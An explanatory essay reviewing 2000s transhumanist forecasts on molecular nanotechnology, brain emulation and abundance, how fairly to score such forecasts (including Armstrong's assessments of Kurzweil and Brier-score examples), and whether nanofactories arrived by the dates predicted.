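# How the transhumanist forecasts of the 2000s on nanotechnology, brain emulation and abundance turned out

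## What did transhumanists in the 2000s forecast, and on what grounds?

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing, disease, the fixed capacity of the brain and eventually death. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957. The organised movement grew up around the journal *Extropy*, which the philosopher Max More co-founded in California in 1988, and the World Transhumanist Association, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce set up in 1998. By the 2000s its writers had institutes and conferences, and many of them, unlike most visionaries, gave dates for the advances they expected.

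Transhumanists in the 2000s made forecasts on subjects from life extension to artificial intelligence. Three were closely related: machines that build products atom by atom, human brains running as software, and an economy in which energy and goods cost almost nothing.

### The forecasters

The best known of these transhumanists is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that technology improves exponentially and that almost everyone misjudges it by extrapolating in straight lines. He predicted that the "Singularity", when technology changes too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, would come in 2045.

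The nanotechnology forecasts go back to the American engineer K. Eric Drexler. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, according to Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, he imagined tiny machines that would build with atomic precision in hard materials like diamond by moving reactive fragments of molecules into position. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle pursued this mechanical approach through the 2000s. They began working together informally in 2000 at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, and by 2010 their Nanofactory Collaboration was a loose network of 25 people at 13 institutions, most of them without dedicated funding for it. The network's introduction to the subject, *What is a Nanofactory?*, has been online since 2006.

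Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002 to press governments to prepare for a technology they thought was close. CRN's advocacy relied heavily on its forecast dates. Treder (2008) acknowledged in *CRN at Five Years Old* that people might treat the group's other positions as academic unless it could show that the matter was urgent. This is a reason to read the dates with some care, though it doesn't make them insincere.

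Bostrom and Anders Sandberg worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which held a two-day workshop on brain emulation in May 2007. Their report, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), is the most cautious of these documents. They describe it as a first draft and stress how speculative much of it is. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier done AI research at Lockheed and NASA, asked how brain emulation would affect wages and growth.

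Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the most prominent voices on the dangers of AI, argued at 19 in a mailing-list post, *Re: Major Technologies* (1999), that the first uses of nanotechnology would be "entirely destructive" and that humanity's main hope was to build AI first. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he proposed finishing a self-improving AI by 2010, before nanotechnology arrived. The plan describes 2010 as a deadline and expressly "not the most likely date", so it shouldn't be counted as a forecast. But in another essay from the same period, quoted in Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010".

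These forecasters read and reviewed one another's work. In his acknowledgments, Kurzweil thanks Freitas for checking the nanotechnology material, lists Merkle, More and the roboticist Hans Moravec among his expert readers, and credits Drexler for ideas. Hanson, Merkle and Freitas all attended the Oxford workshop. Yudkowsky cites a "ballpark figure" of 2013 from Drexler in his essay before offering an earlier one. Similar dates from several of them are therefore weaker evidence than similar dates from strangers would be.

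### What they meant by the three technologies

"Nanotechnology" in the broad sense means any engineering at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Nanotechnology Tomorrows* includes lithography, optics and semiconductor manufacture. "Molecular nanotechnology" is much narrower and refers to a proposal to build large products with machines that put atoms or small molecules exactly where a design calls for them. Its proponents also called it "molecular manufacturing", which GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) treats as roughly synonymous with "atomically precise manufacturing".

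The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, which means making a chemical bond by mechanically pressing a reactive molecule against a chosen site. As the Nanofactory Collaboration describes it, a tool comes down on a workpiece, adds or removes one or more atoms, withdraws, recharges, and repeats the cycle. A single tool would take far too long to make anything a person could hold, so the proposed nanofactory, a desktop machine, would run millions of tiny assembly lines in parallel. It would turn electricity and a simple feedstock such as natural gas or propane into finished goods made of diamond and similarly stiff materials.

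Freitas and Merkle listed four capabilities that such a machine needs:

- mechanosynthesis of diamond-like materials
- programmable assembly of the resulting parts
- massive parallelism in both
- software to design and simulate the machinery

Most of their research effort went into the first.

In whole brain emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom describe it, researchers would scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. A simulation, in their terms, only has to match outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. The appeal is that researchers wouldn't need to understand intelligence, only the parts of the brain, their connections, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom call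 it a hypothesis that this knowledge would be enough, and much of the case for emulation depends on it.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares uploading to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) reduces the requirements to fast parallel computers, fine-grained scans, and good enough models of every type of brain cell.

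Kurzweil's forecast of "effective models for all of the brain" by the mid-2020s was about neuroscience. In the questions and answers for his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he was asked whether the plan was to copy a human brain into a supercomputer. He said he would rather describe it as fully understanding the brain's methods, which engineers would then use to build AI. He expected the copying of individual people to come later. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, he discussed placing the routine scanning and "reinstantiating" of a person in the second half of the century.

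Transhumanists also forecast abundance, meaning that ordinary scarcity would largely end. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* states the strongest form of the nanotechnological version, in which all material needs are met at trivial cost, without human labour or waste, and poverty ends permanently. Kurzweil expected "radical wealth creation" sufficient for any conceivable number of biological humans. He also expected solar panels made with nanotechnology to capture 0.03 percent of the sunlight falling on Earth, which he estimated would meet the world's projected energy needs in 2030.

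### How the forecasts depended on one another

The simplest link is that nanofactories would make goods cheap. If a desktop machine can make almost anything, including another machine like it, from propane and a design file, the price of most objects should fall towards the price of feedstock and power.

Kurzweil's forecast for brain copying also depended on nanotechnology. In the MIT Technology Review interview, he addressed the objection that no scanner outside the skull could resolve individual connections between neurons. He proposed scanning from inside, with robots the size of blood cells travelling through every capillary. Kurzweil (2007) expected sophisticated devices of this kind to be at work in the body and brain by 2029. On this route, a delay in molecular nanotechnology would also delay brain copying. The Oxford roadmap depends less on nanotechnology. It devotes a long chapter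 to scanning, including ways to fix and stain tissue, and discusses non-destructive scanning in an appendix.

Transhumanists also expected nanotechnology to supply the computers. Hanson used Drexler's designs for mechanical nanocomputers to work out what an emulated person might look like. Assuming that a brain needs 10^15 instructions per second, he calculated a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall that would think and move some 260 times faster than ordinary people and draw 16 watts. *How long?* (2008), an explainer that a blogger posted, instead used the expected improvement in computers to date nanotechnology. It gives "I don't know" as the "scientifically correct answer" to its title question, but goes on to argue that molecular manufacturing would have to arrive between 2010 and 2020 if computer hardware was to keep improving on schedule. This argument estimates when the computer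 industry would need the technology, but is not evidence that anyone could deliver it by then.

The last step in the argument was from emulation to growth, and here Hanson disagreed with the nanotechnologists. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he argued that even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 percent of US output. Cutting the cost of labour would matter more, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. The first emulated worker might cost many billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost thousands or less, and an economy that could copy its workers wouldn't have to wait twenty years to raise and train them.

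Hanson's forecast of abundance, unlike Kurzweil's, includes a collapse in wages. In the 1994 paper he imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is willing to be copied as long as the copy can earn a living. Copies multiply until the wage for contract law falls to the least that any such lawyer will accept. Total wealth soars, but humans live well only if they own something. "Abundance" thus covered two different predictions, one about the price of goods and one about the size of the economy.

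Yudkowsky also expected nanotechnology soon, but he expected someone to use it as a weapon, with catastrophic results. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he moved his expected date for the Singularity to around 2008, with a range up to 2020, partly because nanotechnology had "moved waay faster than I expected".

### The grounds they shared

The forecasters all started from physics. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* cites computer models as assurance that molecular manufacturing systems "do not violate existing physical law". On brain emulation, Hanson reasoned that because physics and biochemistry are finite and local, a good enough model of each small unit of the brain must exist, "though it may be hard to find". Sandberg and Bostrom based their case for emulation on the claim that a general-purpose computer can compute anything a physical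 system computes, but added that this doesn't show the computation is feasible in practice.

These arguments are decent, but none of them yields a date. In the *Technology Review* article's own example, engineers knew of the electrical relay in the 1820s and of the idea of a programmable mechanical computer soon after, but relay computers came only much later. The article attributes the delay to the lack of a theory of computation and cites nanotechnology's existing theory as a reason for optimism.

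The dates came from trends in computing. Kurzweil said the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which compounds to a factor of a thousand in ten years, a million in twenty and a billion in thirty. He estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second and expected that much computing to cost around $1,000 by 2020. He also said the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly yearly. These were extrapolations of measured trends, but they support only a forecast about computers unless one also accepts his claim that "everything of importance", including factories and power stations, will in the end consist essentially of information technology and so improve at the same rate.

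Hanson instead extrapolated from the history of world output. In his reconstruction, the growth rate had jumped twice, with farming and with industry, each time by a factor of between 60 and 250. He calculated that another such jump would make the economy double every week to every month, and a comparison with the growth of animal brains suggested a transition "by around 2075". His published inputs don't quite produce these results. Dividing his current doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. At that current rate, the six further doublings that the brain comparison requires would take until the late 2090s. He warned that it would be foolish to expect all such patterns to continue.

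The third ground was self-copying. Freitas and Merkle's nanofactory would consist of the same kinds of parts that it makes. Zyvex Labs expected the first assembler to be crude, but thought it would help build a better one and start "a Moore's law type of improvement pathway", a reference to the long, regular shrinking of the transistor. If one machine could build a copy of itself in a day, and every copy did the same, there would be about a billion after thirty days. Emulated workers would multiply the same way, which is why the forecasts for nanotechnology and emulation both have a long quiet period and then a sudden change. Both therefore depend on when the first working copy arrives, which can't be calculated from the doubling rate.

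### The forecasts and their dates

Twelve forecasts, in wording close to the originals:

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Date due | Conditional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* | by 1999 | Nanotechnology arrives | "No later than 2010" | No |
| CRN, in Treder | c. 2003 | Molecular manufacturing becomes a reality | "Might" by 2010, "likely will" by 2015, "almost certainly will" by 2020 | No |
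| Phoenix of CRN, in The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) | 2003 | "Very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing comes within three decades, perhaps within ten years | 2033 (2013 at the earliest) | No |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Nanotechnology-based devices create "almost any physical product" from inexpensive raw materials | 2020s | No |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10^16 calculations per second for around $1,000 | 2020 | No |
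| Kurzweil | 2005 | "Effective models for all of the brain" | Mid-2020s | No |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Nanotechnology-based solar panels meet the world's energy needs | 2030, the year whose demand he used | No |
| Freitas and Merkle, for the Nanofactory Collaboration | 2006 onwards | Molecular manufacturing "may enable" complex medical nanorobots | "Perhaps by the 2020s" | Yes: their development projection assumes ideal funding, $1–5 million a year |
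| CRN, revised, in Treder | by early 2008 | Molecular manufacturing becomes a reality | "Might" by 2010–2015, "more plausibly will" by 2015–2020, "almost certainly will" by 2020–2025 | No |
| Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum | 2008 | Computers and brain scans fast and cheap enough for emulation; cell models may take longer | "A few decades" | Yes: if current trends continue |
| Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum | 2008 | Next jump in the growth rate of the world economy | "By around 2075" | Yes: if the historical pattern holds |
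| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulation seems achievable "by extrapolations of current technology" | Varies with the detail an emulation needs | Yes |

Cato Institute's *AI Yai Yai* gives a more specific range for Hanson's "few decades", reporting him as saying that neuron-by-neuron modelling of the human brain could succeed within 25 to 50 years. IEET's *Treder’s CRN Develops Nanotech Development Scenarios* (2007) announced story-like scenarios from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) of a world "circa 2020" with molecular manufacturing. CRN's *Nano Tomorrows* states that these scenarios "are not predictions".

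The forecasts of the 2000s rest on earlier work. Drexler set out the vision in 1986 and followed it with *Nanosystems* (1992), which Freitas and Merkle still cite as the first technical case for diamond-based manufacturing. There is little record of Drexler's own forecasts, since the 2013 figure comes only through Yudkowsky, who introduced it with "I believe". Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has chapters set in 2009, 2019 and 2029, and it made the argument about computing power that the 2005 book builds on. By Kurzweil's account, that argument was controversial in 1999 but close to mainstream among informed observers by 2005, when the dispute had moved on to software.

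## How can a twenty-year-old forecast be scored fairly?

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 in enough detail that several people have tried to score its predictions. Estimates of his accuracy range from 7 percent to 94 percent. Much of that gap comes from decisions a scorer must make before checking any facts, such as which sentences to include, what the words mean and how late a prediction can come true and still count.

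### Choosing the claims and dividing them up

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of the book's predictions for 2009 that looked wrong. Kurzweil objected that he had made 108, as the science journalist John Rennie recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). The objection is fair, because picking only the failures or only the successes misrepresents a forecaster's record. A scorer can avoid this by assessing every prediction in a document or a random sample of them. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, did both. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) describes how he drew ten predictions at random and judged five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He then recruited volunteers to assess the whole list.

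The list should contain only forecasts, but these are hard to separate out in Kurzweil's book because it includes conversations with a fictional woman from the future. In the formal text he suggests only that drugs which cut off a tumour's blood supply will help to reduce cancer. The woman then tells him that such treatments have ended most cancers as a major killer, and he answers that he wasn't willing to predict that. Rennie calls this having it both ways. A fair tally leaves out her remark whether or not it came true, just as it leaves out Yudkowsky's 2010 deadline and CRN's scenarios.

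The number of predictions in a book depends on how its text is divided. In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009, and by October he counted 147, while Armstrong got 172 from the same book. The division affects the score because Kurzweil often joins a safe claim to a risky one. Armstrong's list has one entry for "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and another for the remark that local roads are still mostly conventional. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, so the passage earned half marks even though its forecast of smart highways had failed. A reader who re-marked some of the predictions, counting each as correct only if every part was basically right, gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 percent, where Armstrong had given him more than 50.

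Splitting a forecast into separate claims can also hurt the forecaster. If three claims presuppose a fourth, and the fourth fails, one mistake counts four times. There is no single correct way to divide a forecast, but a scorer comparing two forecasters has to divide their forecasts the same way, preferably before looking up the results.

### Deciding what came true, and when

Armstrong published his instructions to the volunteers in a companion post on method. They define a prediction as something that lets you make a profit. The volunteers were to ask whether someone who believed a statement in 1999 could have used it to do better than someone who didn't. They were to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt. If Kurzweil wrote that people would "routinely" do something, the volunteer had to decide what a reader in 1999 would have understood by the word.

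Kurzweil reads his own words more generously. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marks as correct his 1999 prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing iPods worn on sleeves, processors in hearing aids, and a line of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He rates as "essentially correct" the forecast that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, partly by counting each core of a multi-core chip as a computer. Elsewhere he insists on the literal wording, counting displays that project images into the eye as a hit because some existed and he had never said they would be common. Each reading is arguable on its own, but together they amount to choosing whichever reading gives a hit.

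Some outcomes match a forecast only on the surface. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who regularly scores his own published predictions, added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something looks like the predicted event but the underlying achievement isn't what people expected.

Armstrong gave Kurzweil's predictions until 2011 to come true, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format. Kurzweil allows himself somewhat more time. He defends his forecast of a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009 as off by only a few years, since IBM had announced such a machine for 2012. He illustrates his general argument with his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) by 2029. If it happens in 2033, Kurzweil says, Kapor will win the money,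 but Kurzweil's vision will have been "essentially correct", because Kapor is implying that he is off by centuries.

He is right that a delay of four years would still refute somebody who said "never". But the forecast would have missed for anyone who had planned around the date, and Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. A scorer can record both facts by noting the miss and calculating a delay ratio, the time a milestone took divided by the time forecast for it. On IBM's schedule, the supercomputer would take 13 years instead of 10, a ratio of 1.3. The Turing test bet dates from 2002, so success in 2033 would take 31 years instead of 27, a ratio of about 1.15.

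Forecasts that give a range also need a rule. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong reduced phrases like "during this century" to one year by using either a date the forecaster had given or the midpoint of the range. A midpoint works for a delay ratio but would be harsh as a deadline, since a forecast for "the 2020s" would count as wrong if it hadn't come true by the middle of the decade.

Giving a forecast extra time can also produce false hits. Kurzweil predicted that most teaching and most meetings would be remote by 2019. Both claims were false in 2019 and became true in 2020 because of the pandemic, which had nothing to do with his reasons for making them.

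### Conditional and open forecasts

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if something else happens first. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat these as valid but narrower predictions. They distinguish scenarios, in which an event leads to certain consequences, from plans, in which anyone who carries out certain steps will reach a certain goal. Their example of a plan is building AI by whole brain emulation.

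If a forecast depends on a condition that was never met, it is untested and should be scored as neither right nor wrong. Freitas and Merkle assumed $1–5 million a year for their nanofactory work, so a scorer should first check whether they got it. To keep conditions from becoming excuses, a scorer should count only those that appear in the original forecast and are specific enough to check. A stated amount of funding meets that standard. Hanson's condition for his brain emulation forecast, "if current trends continue", is harder to apply because the scorer has to decide which trends he meant and how closely reality had to follow them.

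In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks dates his predictions either "by" a year or "no earlier than" a year, and marks each one only when its outcome can be determined. A "by 2030" forecast succeeds as soon as the event happens, but can't fail until the end of 2030. The reverse is true of a "no earlier than 2030" forecast, which fails if the event happens before 2030 and succeeds if 2030 begins without it. Almost all the transhumanist forecasts take the "by" form. A tally that counts the early successes and leaves the rest open, because their dates have not yet passed, will therefore overstate the forecaster's accuracy until the last forecast comes due.

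As of December 2026, several forecasts from the 2000s are still open, including Kurzweil's for desktop manufacturing and solar power, Phoenix's "three decades" and Hanson's jump in growth. The last of CRN's revised dates passed at the end of 2025.

### Turning words into probabilities

The bet that Josh Storrs Hall offered Robin Hanson on a nanotechnology mailing list in 1991 is easier to score than most forecasts of the time because it specifies a date, odds and definitions. Hanson reprints the terms in *I Was Wrong*. Hall offered two-to-one odds that by 1 January 2010 a robot would be able to clean an ordinary house, which he defined as vacuuming, dusting and scrubbing the bathroom fixtures, and that nobody would yet have copied a living human brain into a working computer. Both predictions had to be correct for Hall to win.

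When forecasters state probabilities, the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, averaged over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers "50 percent" to everything gets 0.25.

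Suppose that in 2005 a forecaster made three predictions for 2015. She gave cheap video calls a 90 percent chance and a crewed landing on Mars a 30 percent chance, and she called household robots that do the laundry "likely". Only the video calls had arrived by 2015.

| Forecast | Probability | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video calls | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Mars landing | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
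| Laundry robots, "likely" read as 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Laundry robots, "likely" read as 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |

If "likely" means 0.6, her score is 0.46 divided by 3, or about 0.15, which is much better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50 percent each time. If it means 0.8, her score is 0.74 divided by 3, or about 0.25, which is about the same as answering 50 percent. If the robots had arrived, she would have scored better with 0.8 than with 0.6, at about 0.05 instead of 0.09.

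CRN's phrases "might", "likely will" and "almost certainly will" come closer to stated probabilities than most forecasts of the period. A careful scorer would assign each phrase a range of probabilities in advance and report the score at both ends of the range. Three phrases about a single event are far too few to test calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. Testing calibration requires many forecasts, to see whether about 70 percent of the things called 70 percent likely happened.

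### Armstrong's two assessments

For the 2009 predictions, Armstrong recruited volunteers on Less Wrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and on Reddit's futurology board. Eighteen people signed up and nine finished. Each received the 172 statements in a different random order and marked them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. One volunteer marked all 172 and the least active marked ten. Meanwhile, Malo Bourgon organised a second group through Youtopia, a site for volunteers, and its members could choose which statements to mark.

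In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. This time 34 people marked statements, and 24 of them marked all 105.

| | 2009, direct volunteers | 2009, Youtopia | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 172 | 171 | 105 |
| Assessments | 531 | 204 | 3,078 |
| Latest date allowed | 2011 | 2011 | 2019 |
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
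| Cannot decide | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 16% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 41% | just over 50% |

Armstrong and colleagues regard the Youtopia result as less rigorous because that group's work was neither blinded nor randomised. But its members marked all but one of the 172 statements, so most of the gap must come from how they judged rather than which statements they marked. They also weren't told to judge each statement separately, so a false claim may have led them to mark down a true one beside it. Two groups marking nearly the same list differed by 12 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two forecasters would mean little.

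In January 2010, Kurzweil counted 89 of his 108 predictions as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, a combined 94 percent. He called three others partially correct, two about ten years off and one "just wrong". By October he counted 115 of 147 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, a combined 86 percent, with 17 partially correct and three wrong. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him, has repeated the 86 percent figure. Dan Luu, who marks more strictly, puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent.

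Armstrong and colleagues call 42 percent impressive for predictions this specific, and they take it as support for Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing. They are less impressed by how he graded his own predictions, which they think implies that he makes poor use of feedback. They recommend paying more attention to his model than to his personal judgement.

The book attaches no probabilities to its claims, so his confidence can't be given a Brier score directly. It can be estimated if each flat statement is read as 90 percent confident and "weakly true" counts as true. Leaving out the undecided cases, the direct volunteers gave 228 favourable verdicts and 245 unfavourable ones, which gives a score of about 0.42. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 percent" throughout would have scored 0.25.

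The fall from 42 to 24 percent between the two dates suggests that Kurzweil's predictions got worse the further ahead he looked, but the scores aren't fully comparable, because the 2019 volunteers were different people and had no two-year grace period to apply. Kurzweil may also be right about what will happen but wrong about the speed. Armstrong proposed marking the 2019 list again in 2029, in case everything takes 1.5 times as long as predicted, and in 2039, in case it takes twice as long. He also warned that many of the predictions, once true, will stay true, so the score should rise with time anyway.

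### Which subjects he got right

Armstrong published the average mark for each of the 2019 predictions, with 1 for true and 5 for false. The two with the best marks, both about society, were that a human underclass would still be an issue (1.3) and that people would protect themselves with near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made (1.4). Five predictions, all about virtual reality, got a 5 from everyone who marked them. They included a fully convincing artificial sense of touch and phone calls that routinely project three-dimensional images.

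Kurzweil's computer hardware forecasts did badly where they required new materials or a complete changeover. He predicted that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon atoms) would be a common form of circuitry by 2019, but chips were still silicon. Of these examples, this is the closest to a nanotechnology forecast. The assessors disagreed more about his claim that electronic memory would have "fully replaced" spinning disks than about almost any other, and Armstrong considered it false. Kurzweil also predicted a life expectancy of over one hundred. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) gives the actual American figure as 78.9 years, after three years of decline.

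Kurzweil's software forecasts seem to have turned out better. A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* around 2020 had noticed in the 2009 list that he overestimated change in hardware and biology but did much better on software. The reader thought the 2019 list showed this even more clearly, and cited speech recognition, live captions and translation apps. Several of these had become good only in the previous few years and would have been hard to foresee from the language software of 1999.

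That is an informed impression rather than a count. Another reader used principal component analysis to look for clusters in the 2019 marks and found no dominant pattern. The strongest component explained only 14 percent of the variation, though the reader wasn't sure the analysis had been run correctly. If the impression is right, it is bad news for the forecasts of nanofactories and brain emulation, which depend heavily on new hardware and biology.

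### Objections to the scores

Rennie argues that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they are close to unfalsifiable. His main example is a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and surroundings. This was false if taken literally. If it meant only that small devices would do the work of computers, it was already true when he said it, because people in the audience probably had smartphones in their pockets. Kurzweil replied to his critics that reviews of his record should avoid "myopic interpretations" of his words and of current reality.

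The volunteers' marks suggest that vagueness is a real but limited problem. The volunteers reached a verdict on about nine statements in ten, and in the 2009 exercise 59 percent of their marks were at either end of the scale. They also agreed with one another fairly well. In the 2019 exercise, the standard deviation of the marks for a single statement, which measures their spread, averaged 0.97. Perfect agreement would give 0, and an even spread across all five marks would give 1.4. Vagueness doesn't always help the forecaster because, as one reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out, a statement that people misunderstand becomes more or less a random claim, and most random claims are false.

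Rennie and Kurzweil also disagreed about facts. Kurzweil said that "many if not most" chips made in 2010 were three-dimensional. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey which projected that even by 2015 such chips would make up about 25 percent of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest. Rennie has the stronger case here, and Kurzweil's claim fails even if its wording is read generously.

A second objection is that the predictions aren't independent. Someone who expects computers to keep improving can make separate forecasts about laptops, supercomputers and software, which will tend to succeed or fail together. The five unanimous failures of 2019 are close to one failure, since a single mistake about virtual reality accounts for them all. This correlation makes the score less reliable without biasing it in either direction, because 105 related predictions carry much less information than 105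 independent ones. The best remedy is to group the predictions by the assumption they depend on and report each group separately.

Easy predictions raise the score. Armstrong told his volunteers not to penalise triviality, because things often look obvious only afterwards, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as fully true. A forecaster could therefore reach almost any score by adding enough safe statements. Weighting each statement by its difficulty would solve this, but that requires a record of how difficult it seemed in 1999. One reader, who was in high school when the book came out, remembered marking agreement or disagreement in the margins and offered to look for the copy.

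Those margins would also help with the lack of a baseline. Armstrong is right that even 30 percent is much better than chance, because these weren't yes-or-no questions, but chance is a weak baseline. Random sentences would nearly all be false, and any well-informed person would beat them. A more useful comparison would be with what other people expected at the time. Armstrong strongly suspected that most people's predictions in 1999 for 2019 would have been a lot worse than Kurzweil's, but he had no set of them to score. A comment on his post on method proposed scoring a 1998 book of dated predictions by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically. McMoneagle expected a cure for most cancers by 2008 and an average computer with 128 megabytes of memory that year. Another proposal was to test the assessors by giving some of them each prediction and others its opposite. If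 the two scores added up to more than 100 percent, that would show that assessors tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

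## Did molecular nanotechnology arrive when it was forecast?

Molecular nanotechnology has not arrived. In *Engines of Creation at 40*, an essay sympathetic to Drexler, Ventura (2026) writes that the nanofactory "remains a long-term goal" forty years after Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Every firm, unconditional forecast whose date has passed was wrong. Some forecasts are still open, and the most detailed plan depended on funding that didn't come on schedule.

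The underlying chemistry has progressed, though. In May 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported building small carbon structures on silicon by mechanosynthesis, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors.

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) forecast "exponential general-purpose molecular manufacturing", which it described as including automated tabletop factories that could build duplicates of themselves in less than a day. Ventura lists many advances since 1986, including artificial molecular machines, DNA folded into designed shapes and AI tools for designing proteins. None of them amounts to what CRN forecast, and Ventura points out that a molecular motor isn't necessarily an assembler.

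The delay ratios below are minimums because they include only the years up to now. They will keep rising until someone builds molecular nanotechnology.

| Forecast | Date due | Result by December 2026 | Delay ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, by 1999: nanotechnology arrives | 2010 | Missed | 2.5 |
| CRN, 2003: "likely" | 2015 | Missed | 1.9 |
| CRN, 2003: "almost certainly" | 2020 | Missed | 1.4 |
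| CRN, 2008: "almost certainly" | 2025 at the latest | Missed | 1.1 |
| Phoenix, 2003: "very little doubt" | 2033 | Open | – |
| Kurzweil, 2005: mature nanotechnology, desktop manufacturing | End of 2029 | Open, but he has since given later dates | – |
| Freitas and Merkle, 2007: simple nanofactory | Year 16 of a funded programme | Untested | – |

### The forecasts with dates

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) originally said that molecular nanotechnology "might" arrive by 2010, "likely will" by 2015 and "almost certainly will" by 2020. In June 2015, GiveWell found that academics were paying little explicit attention to the technology, which it called atomically precise manufacturing, though a few small non-profits were working on it.

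Suppose "might" means 20 to 50 percent, "likely will" means 60 to 80 percent and "almost certainly will" means 90 to 99 percent. CRN's timeline then has a Brier score between 0.40 and 0.62, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering "50 percent" each time. All three statements are about one event, so the score counts the same mistake three times. Most of the score comes from the "almost certainly will" statement. Saying in 2003 that nanofactories might exist by 2010 was optimistic, but it allowed for a good chance that they would not.

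Treder (2005), in *A Time to Prepare*, gave the same dates with the condition "Assuming the theory works", and added that nobody had found a problem with the theory yet. The condition doesn't excuse the missed forecast, because even a correct theory can take much more than 15 years to turn into a machine.

A disclaimer from the following year does not withdraw the dates either. In *Predicting the Future*, Treder (2006) wrote that CRN "doesn't claim to predict the future", just after saying that it had "solid grounds" for its dates. He went on to caution, sensibly, that nanofactories might look and work differently from what people expected, but this concerned the details of the machine and not when it would arrive.

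The 2008 revision should have worried CRN more than it did. Treder acknowledged that the five-year-old group's expected dates had moved back by about five years. The far end of the new range was 17 years away, as the "almost certainly" date had been in 2003. Yet he described "remarkable progress" in the enabling technologies during those years and concluded that "uncertainty is being removed". If five years of remarkable progress brought the goal no closer, either the progress was in the wrong areas or the original estimate of the time needed was much too short.

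Phoenix allowed more time than his own organisation did. His outer date is 2033, and he mentioned ten years only as a possibility. But his 2003 article, republished by The Kurzweil Library, also contains some shorter-range claims. He wrote that molecular nanotechnology would "surely become a priority within a few years", which GiveWell's review contradicts. He thought a successful programme might need billions of dollars in 2003 but perhaps only $100 million a decade later. If the technology wasn't widely available by then, he expected laboratories around the world to develop it, but they didn't.

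Phoenix's 2033 date could still be met, but it looks doubtful. Freitas and Merkle allowed 11 years and hundreds of millions of dollars to get from the first placement of carbon atoms to a simple nanofactory. Only about seven years remain, so research would have to go considerably faster than they assumed.

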